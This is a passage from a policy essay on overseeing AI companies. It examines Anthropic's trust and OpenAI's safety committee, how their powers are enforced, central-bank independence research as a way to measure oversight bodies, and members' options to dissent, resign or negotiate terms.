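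Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. That makes it harder for investors to dismantle the trust for profit, but two of the founders are the executives whom the trust's directors supervise. Requiring employees' agreement is some protection, since many of them joined Anthropic for its mission. At OpenAI in 2023, though, nearly all the staff sided with the chief executive against the board.

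The balance may shift toward the trust later. The trust's share has no expiry date, but the founders' share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their company for 90 days. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so nobody could replace the whole board in a single year.

#### What the trust can stop

The trust has no direct power over a model's release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, in the newsletter Popular AI (2026), reports that the filing denies trustees authority over daily management or strategy. Frazier had also seen no explicit requirement that a decision to release a dangerous model go to the board. According to loops, Anthropic must tell the trust in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. This notice gives the trustees time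 to act through their directors.

Two of those directors, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee. If they approved a release that the trustees thought reckless, the trustees could advise against it or replace them. Replacing a director is milder than dismissing a chief executive, but still a clumsy way to delay one product. A right to require a full board vote on a specific release would be more precise and would leave the decision with people accountable for the company.

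Trustees do have a public voice, since Anthropic's first annual report on its public benefit ends with about two pages of their commentary (Anthropic, 2026). The company describes the trust as "providing a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI" (Anthropic, 2026). A list of the times trustees advised against something, with secret details removed, would help readers judge how well the check works.

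### Comparing the outside enforcers

A right to block is only as effective as its enforcement. If OpenAI released a model that its committee had halted, someone would have to make the company withdraw it.

| Means of enforcement | What it has achieved | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Company charter | Gives Anthropic's trust its board seats without management's permission | People with enough votes can change it |
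| Contract | Gives OpenAI's committee a right of approval | The two parties share most of their directors |
| Attorney general | Obtained 20 commitments from OpenAI | Little is public about enforcement since |
| Court | Brought out the committee's two formal delays | Slow, and may not restore what the body lost |
| Legislature | Restored the nuclear safety board's access in 2019 | Took 19 months, and the host later tested the new rules |

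The charter works fastest because it operates through votes. A trust with the right to elect four directors can elect them without going to court. A charter can also change what directors are allowed to consider, as OpenAI's does on safety. But a director who puts revenue first can describe the decision in terms of the mission, and an outsider would find that hard to disprove.

A contract can be more specific, for example by requiring written approval before a launch. But to enforce OpenAI's contract, the foundation might have to sue the company, and most of the people deciding whether to sue would be directors of both. The contract could let someone else enforce it, such as a state attorney general. OpenAI could fairly object that an official might then second-guess every launch, so the contract could limit the official to the factual question of whether the company had obtained the approval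 it needed.

Attorneys general are well placed to be the outside enforcer because they supervise charities and don't depend on the company for money or access. The agreements give the two states regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders, as well as experts whom the nonprofit pays for. The nonprofit must also give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) also lists advance notice of significant changes in governance.

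But the states had the most leverage when OpenAI needed them not to object to its restructuring. Nothing about their meetings since then is public, so they may have pressed the company hard over Hugging Face or barely at all. Attorneys general also have many other cases, and their priorities may change after an election. OpenAI's planned public share sale, which it expects in 2027 or sooner, would be a good time for them to insist on publishing the committee's contract. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the committee's rights will survive the sale.

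Courts are better at finding out what happened than at stopping it in time. Under oath, Kolter answered a question he had declined to answer for a reporter, although the lawsuit was not about the committee. The dismissed inspectors general won a ruling but did not get their jobs back. A contract can make a timely halt more likely by stating that a launch without approval is a breach and that a judge may stop the launch at once, though a judge could still refuse.

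Legislatures can regulate every company, including those that never promised anything. California's AI safety law, SB 53, takes an intermediate approach by making developers liable for breaking their own published safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate framework to comply with that law and with a European code. The new framework mostly covers models released outside the company, whereas its older Preparedness Framework also covers internal use. Not For Private Gain calls the new document watered down. OpenAI kept the older framework in effect but left some of its promises out of the document that the state can enforce.

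When a law punishes companies for breaking their own promises, they have a reason to promise less. The law can limit this by setting the minimum that those promises must cover, such as internal testing. Legislators would then have to keep that minimum up to date in a field that changes every few months. Even so, the Hugging Face attack shows why it should include internal testing.

### Whether the body will use its power

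Sceptics expect that a body with the power to block its host will either be captured or never use that power. A host has little reason to care who sits on a panel that only advises, but a strong reason to care when the members can delay a product worth billions of dollars. The two directors who joined OpenAI's board in July 2026 both ran companies that were significant customers of OpenAI. Members may also be reluctant to block their host because they have to live with the consequences, and most of the directors who dismissed Altman lost their seats.

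The two formal delays by OpenAI's committee are evidence against the claim that a power to block always goes unused. They are also some evidence against capture, but not much unless we know how much they hurt the company. A committee might delay a minor model for a week and still approve the one release it should have stopped. Kolter's report that nobody pushed back could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee has not yet asked for anything painful.

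The informal delays may be more revealing. The committee's requests for more data delayed releases, whereas OpenAI told its well-being council that it meant to launch the erotic chatbot despite the members' objections. Institutions tend to answer questions from people who can block their decisions. A count of formal vetoes therefore understates the effect of a blocking power, and a body that has never vetoed anything isn't necessarily weak.

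On some subjects, advice can still achieve more than a veto. Meta's Oversight Board had its biggest effects through recommendations, not binding rulings. A veto suits a decision with a clear date, such as a product launch, but does much less about a gradual problem, where the body mainly needs access and staff. If a reluctant host will grant only one of the two, a well-informed adviser that can publish is probably worth more than a body that has a veto but rarely hears what is going on.

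Where a veto does fit, designers can make it easier to use. If every major release needs the body's approval, delaying one becomes a routine decision rather than a confrontation. The body could also have milder options, such as approving a release only to a limited group of users. Members could block a release with less risk to themselves if the host couldn't remove them for it, and outsiders could better judge how the body uses the veto if it published each use after six months.

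The host needs protection as well. A mistaken block could keep a useful medical tool from patients, or leave a company's customers without a defence against attackers who already have a similar model. Members of the body wouldn't have to answer for that harm as an executive would. A block could therefore lapse after 30 days unless the body renewed it with written reasons, and the company could appeal to an arbitrator both sides had chosen in advance. Dutch works council law combines delay and appeal in a similar way. The arbitrator would need security clearance for the company's secrets and enough technical help to rule within days. This would be expensive, but much less so than a mistaken delay.

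## Checking whether a body still works and what its members can do

A written power, such as the OpenAI committee's right to delay a release, doesn't show how freely its holders can use it. Economists ran into this problem with central banks. Argentine law gave the governor of the central bank a four-year term, but between 1950 and 1989 governors lasted about a year on average, because by tradition they offered to resign whenever the government, or even the finance minister, changed. *The independence of regulatory authorities* notes that research on formal independence began with central banks and later spread to other public bodies.

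### How economists scored central banks

Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, scored the central bank laws of up to 72 countries in each of four periods between 1950 and 1989. They scored 16 legal features from 0 (least independent) to 1. For example, a governor's term of more than eight years scored 1, and a term of under four years scored 0. A rule that allowed dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy scored 0.83. In the combined score, rules about the governor counted for 20%, the bank's role in making policy 15%, its stated objectives 15%, and limits on its lending to the government 50%. In the 1980s, West Germany scored highest at 0.69 and Poland lowest at 0.10.

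By this measure industrial and developing countries looked much the same, with medians of 0.33 and 0.34. But no law covers every possible dispute between a bank and a government, and officials may ignore even a clear law. Cukierman and colleagues therefore counted how often each country changed its governor, which ranged from 0.03 times a year in Iceland to 0.93 in Argentina. They suggested that independence suffers seriously above a threshold somewhere between 0.2 and 0.25 changes a year, when a governor typically serves for less time than a government. Low turnover is harder to interpret, since a governor may keep the job for years by being obedient. They also sent monetary specialists a questionnaire about actual practice and got usable answers for 23 countries.

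The legal scores and the turnover rates were almost unrelated, and they predicted inflation in different groups of countries. In industrial countries, stronger laws went with lower inflation. The limits on lending accounted for this, while the rules on appointing and dismissing governors added nothing significant. In developing countries, the legal scores did not predict inflation, but turnover was a strong predictor.

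To keep a few cases of extreme inflation from dominating the results, the study used D = π/(1 + π), the share of its value that money loses in a year, where π is the inflation rate. At 100% inflation, D is 0.5. In developing countries, one additional change of governor per year was associated with a D 0.28 higher. A country that changes governor every two years instead of every five has 0.3 more changes a year, which corresponds to a D about 0.08 higher. For a country that would otherwise have 10% inflation, that would mean about 21%.

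Turnover explains only part of that. Cukierman and colleagues found that high inflation in one decade also predicted more turnover of central bank governors in the next, as one would expect if governments blame governors for rising prices. Frequent departures from an oversight body may likewise result from some other problem at the host.

### Later criticism

A simple turnover rate doesn't distinguish a retirement from a sacking. Vuletin and Zhu (2011), in *Replacing a “Disobedient” Central Bank Governor with a “Docile” One*, looked separately at governors leaving early and at successors coming from the government's own ranks. Their results show that only these kinds of turnover raise inflation, according to Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*.

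Legal scores have problems too, because researchers have to choose the items and weights. Hanretty and Koop, in *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, tested such items on 175 agencies and found that some common ones didn't fit, including how the agency's head is appointed, which many people would look at first.

In *Shall the law set them free?*, Hanretty and Koop (2012) then compared law with practice at 87 regulators in Western Europe. They treated high turnover among chief executives, and the arrival of a new chief executive within six months of a change of government, as signs of political control. Regulators with stronger legal protection were more independent in practice. So were regulators in countries with a stronger rule of law, and in those where more parties had to agree before the government could act. Clear dismissals were rare, because most executives "jump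 before they are pushed". Far more often, the government didn't reappoint someone. Portugal, for instance, didn't reappoint the head of its competition authority after he had quarreled with ministers over his action against former state-owned utilities.

*(In)dependent Central Banks* (Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) examines 317 appointments of central bank governors in 57 countries between 1985 and 2020. It rates the independence of each appointment using the governor's ties to the government, press coverage at the time, and the judgment of academic economists in the country. Appointments did not become more independent as the laws on central bank independence improved. Where banks had gained control of monetary policy, reforms meant to protect governors from politics were associated with more political appointments. Governments that had lost one means of control seem to have turned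 to another, though less so when they were trying to join the European Union or were in an IMF program.

Bolhuis and colleagues reach a similar result with newer data. They judged 50 of 132 changes of governor in 28 countries (38%) to be politically motivated, and the share in each country was only weakly related to its legal score. In doubtful cases, the three researchers read the news reports separately. Because they relied on news reports, they would count a governor's removal as routine if ministers had forced it quietly.

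The law still matters. *Inflation and Central Bank Independence* (Klomp and de Haan, 2010) pooled 59 studies and found publication bias, but also a genuine effect of independence on inflation, whichever indicator was used.

The central bank findings apply only partly to ethics boards and embedded assessors. Central banks set policy, while most of these boards and assessors only advise, and no measure comparable to the inflation rate shows whether an ethics board has done any good. But the research gives good reason to check a body's practice separately from its charter, and to examine new appointments closely just after a host has given its oversight body more power.

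### Judging a body from its records

The reviewer, who may be a journalist, a funder or a member of the body, should first choose a period, such as the past year, and read the mandate. They should then use press releases, product notes, contracts, budgets and regulatory filings to list every decision in that period that fell within the mandate. They should do this before looking at what the host referred to the body, since those referrals leave out whatever the host kept back. People will disagree about which decisions fall within the mandate, so two reviewers should sort them separately and publish the cases on which they differ.

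For each decision, the reviewer then needs the date the body received the full proposal and the date the host committed itself by announcing the plan, signing a contract or setting a launch date. After that, the reviewer can go through the body's requests for information, recommendations and membership list.

The table applies six measures to an invented company that sells home-monitoring devices and has a seven-seat safety council. The figures are made up and cover one year.

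| Measure | How to count it | Invented result | Possible innocent cause of a poor result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant decisions referred | Decisions sent to the body, out of all relevant decisions | 9 of 24 launches (38%) | The list includes trivial updates |
| Referred before commitment | Decisions sent before the host committed itself, out of all relevant decisions | 5 of 24 (21%) | Some launches were urgent security fixes |
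| Requests met in full | Complete answers, out of all requests | 21 of 30 (70%) | Some of the records never existed |
| Days to reply | Median for all requests, treating unmet ones as still open | 19 days | Many requests arrived at once |
| Seats vacant | Months that seats stood empty, out of all the months they could have been filled | 7 of 84 (8%) | A member fell ill and a replacement needed vetting |
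| Recommendations that changed a decision | Those the host adopted and had not already planned, out of all recommendations | 2 of 12 (17%) | The host's plans were already sound |

The company could make several of these figures look better without lying. It could say that 56% of referrals were on time, which is true of the 9 launches it referred but ignores the 15 it didn't. It could also report the reply time only for requests it answered, so that leaving difficult requests unanswered would improve the figure.

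The last row needs the most work. The council made 12 recommendations and the company adopted 5, so its annual report gives an adoption rate of 42%. But planning documents from before the council's advice show that the company had already scheduled 3 of the 5, so only 2 of the 12 recommendations, or 17%, changed a decision. Meta's figures have a similar problem, because its favorable total includes work it says it was already doing. The reviewer should also check where the earlier plans came from. If an engineer added one of the three scheduled items after a council member suggested it informally, the council deserves the credit, and its influence rises from 17% to 25%.

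A low rate of influence can be a sign of success. Engineers who know what the council will object to may drop a bad idea before anyone refers it, and a question at a meeting may change a plan before the council writes a recommendation. In a study based on more than forty interviews, the Institute for Government found six sources of influence for British parliamentary committees and advised them to spend more time on the "softer" ones. A reviewer can look for this kind of influence by asking for dated drafts of a few plans and talking to the people who changed them. The other recommendations may also have been poor, in which case the company was right to refuse them.

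Good figures can also be misleading. If the nine unmet requests were the only ones about break-ins and false alarms, a 70% success rate means very little. Members can guard against this by marking each request as essential to a finding or merely useful when they make it. A council that wants to look influential can also recommend only what it expects to get.

Besides counting empty seats, the reviewer should ask of each departure whether the member left early, whether it happened within six months of a change in the host's leadership, and whether the successor had worked for the host. These are rough versions of the signs used by Hanretty and Koop and by Vuletin and Zhu. One yes means little, but several in a year need an explanation.

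The six results should stay separate, because an average would hide the company's poor record on referrals behind its decent record on requests. A faster reply deadline would do nothing about the 15 launches the council never saw. The reviewer should pick one or two of those launches, ask whether the council could have reached an unwelcome finding about them, and give the company a chance to explain before publishing.

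Outsiders often can't get the logs they need for some of these measures. They should then mark the result as unknown, not zero, and ask the body to publish the totals, since the number of requests a host refused, for example, seldom reveals a secret.

### Speaking up or leaving

Members who find that their body no longer works can leave or try to change it. The economist Albert Hirschman called these two basic responses to an organization in decline exit and voice. Heins (2020) quotes his definition of voice as "any attempt at all to change, rather than to escape from" a bad situation. Hirschman at first thought that exit generally involved no sacrifice, except for people who felt loyal, and that voice took time and effort. The wave of protest after the American invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings in 1970 led him to conclude that this reasoning applied only in normal times.

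Being able to leave can strengthen members' voice. In Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, leaders can change policy to keep people from leaving, and voice gives members a share of the gains from their staying. Members therefore have leverage only if their departure would hurt the host. OpenAI's employees had a lot of leverage in 2023, when nearly all of them threatened to leave. Seven part-time advisers have much less, unless the host badly needs their reputations, perhaps because it is about to sell shares or face a parliamentary inquiry.

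The mildest way for a member to object is to record a dissent, with reasons and a date. It rarely changes the decision, but if harm follows, the host can't claim that nobody warned it. A dissent works best where others can read it. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, publishes the views of members who disagree with a ruling. For a dissent to be useful later, the rules must require the host to keep it in the minutes and to let the member keep a copy.

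Members can also publish the limits on their work if they have secured the right to do so, as Apollo did with OpenAI. This warns readers but may not restore access, as the US nuclear safety board found after listing the requests it had been refused.

Members can go further by appealing to an outside enforcer. They need to know who can receive the complaint, whether they may share confidential material, and whether the recipient can order the host to do anything. Congress took 19 months to fix the nuclear board's access rule. An appeal is therefore a poor way to stop a product launch that is a week away, unless the agreement names someone who can act within days.

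Resignation is the most visible choice, and the evidence on its effects is mixed. Hanretty and Koop report that the head of Norway's financial regulator left in May 1992 after a dispute with the agency's board and the finance ministry. The government appointed a successor only after parliament had reaffirmed the agency's role as "an independent and strengthened organisation for financial supervision". That looks like a good result, although parliament may have had other reasons. The head of Denmark's environment agency also resigned for political reasons, believing that a new government wanted to underfund environmental work, but Hanretty and Koop report no similar response. Axon announced its pause the day before nine members resigned, so the resignations themselves can't have caused it.

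A member who resigns alone makes it easy for the host to appoint someone more agreeable. A group resignation is harder to dismiss as a personal quarrel and may leave the body without a quorum. That puts pressure on a host that needs the body's approval, but it helps a host that wants the body to stop working. In both cases, the people who leave lose their access, and those who remain are usually weaker. In a far graver case, Hirschman suspected that his book came partly from repressed guilt about having emigrated from Nazi Germany and left a weakened Jewish community behind, even though effective protest there had been impossible.

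Staying can be the better choice. Valfrid Paulsson, the first head of Sweden's environmental protection agency, successfully protested against a government plan to dam a river and later served under two conservative governments. Hanretty and Koop looked at the 26 chief executives in their data who had served at least 12 years and found little sign that they had lasted by being obedient. But those executives ran agencies with staff and legal powers. An adviser who stays on a powerless council may achieve nothing while the host keeps using their name.

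Members can make it easier to decide whether to resign by agreeing in advance on what would make them leave. They might agree to issue a public notice after the host makes two announcements in a year without referring them to the body, and to resign together after a third. Telling the host about the agreement makes the threat more credible and gives the host a chance to change course. It also commits members to leaving over what may be a misunderstanding, so they should hear the host's explanation before they resign.

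### Terms to secure before joining

Most of these choices depend on what a member signed when they joined. A broad non-disclosure agreement can rule out nearly all of them, including truthfully explaining a resignation. OpenAI's 2025 contracts with evaluators show how restrictive such clauses can be.

A candidate can accept an agreement that keeps product designs, personal data and security flaws secret, as long as it lets a member say four things without permission: whether the body reviewed a given decision, what kind of information the host withheld, that the member dissented, and why the member left. The agreement should also allow confidential disclosure to named authorities, such as a regulator, a legislative committee or an attorney general. It should not include a promise not to criticize the host.

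The host also shouldn't be able to withhold fees already earned because a member spoke within the rules, and it should pay for the member's legal defense if someone sues over a permitted statement. A single fixed term, long enough to learn the job, removes the temptation to soften a report in the hope of reappointment. In Britain, some observers thought ministers had declined to reappoint the head of the Office of Fair Trading because he refused politically motivated demands for inquiries. A single term would have removed that threat, but it also forces a host to lose good members.

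Hosts may reasonably worry that a member might threaten to go public just to win an argument, or might reveal a secret by mistake. The agreement can require members to give five working days' notice of any public statement, so that the host can point out confidential details, without giving it a veto over the rest. In an emergency, the member could go straight to one of the named authorities.

The best time to ask for these terms is before the host announces the member's name. Until then, the host still wants the candidate to join, and losing several good candidates over the same clause would embarrass it. Candidates who know of one another can ask together. If the host won't even let members say that they were not consulted, candidates can still decline the appointment rather than have to resign later.
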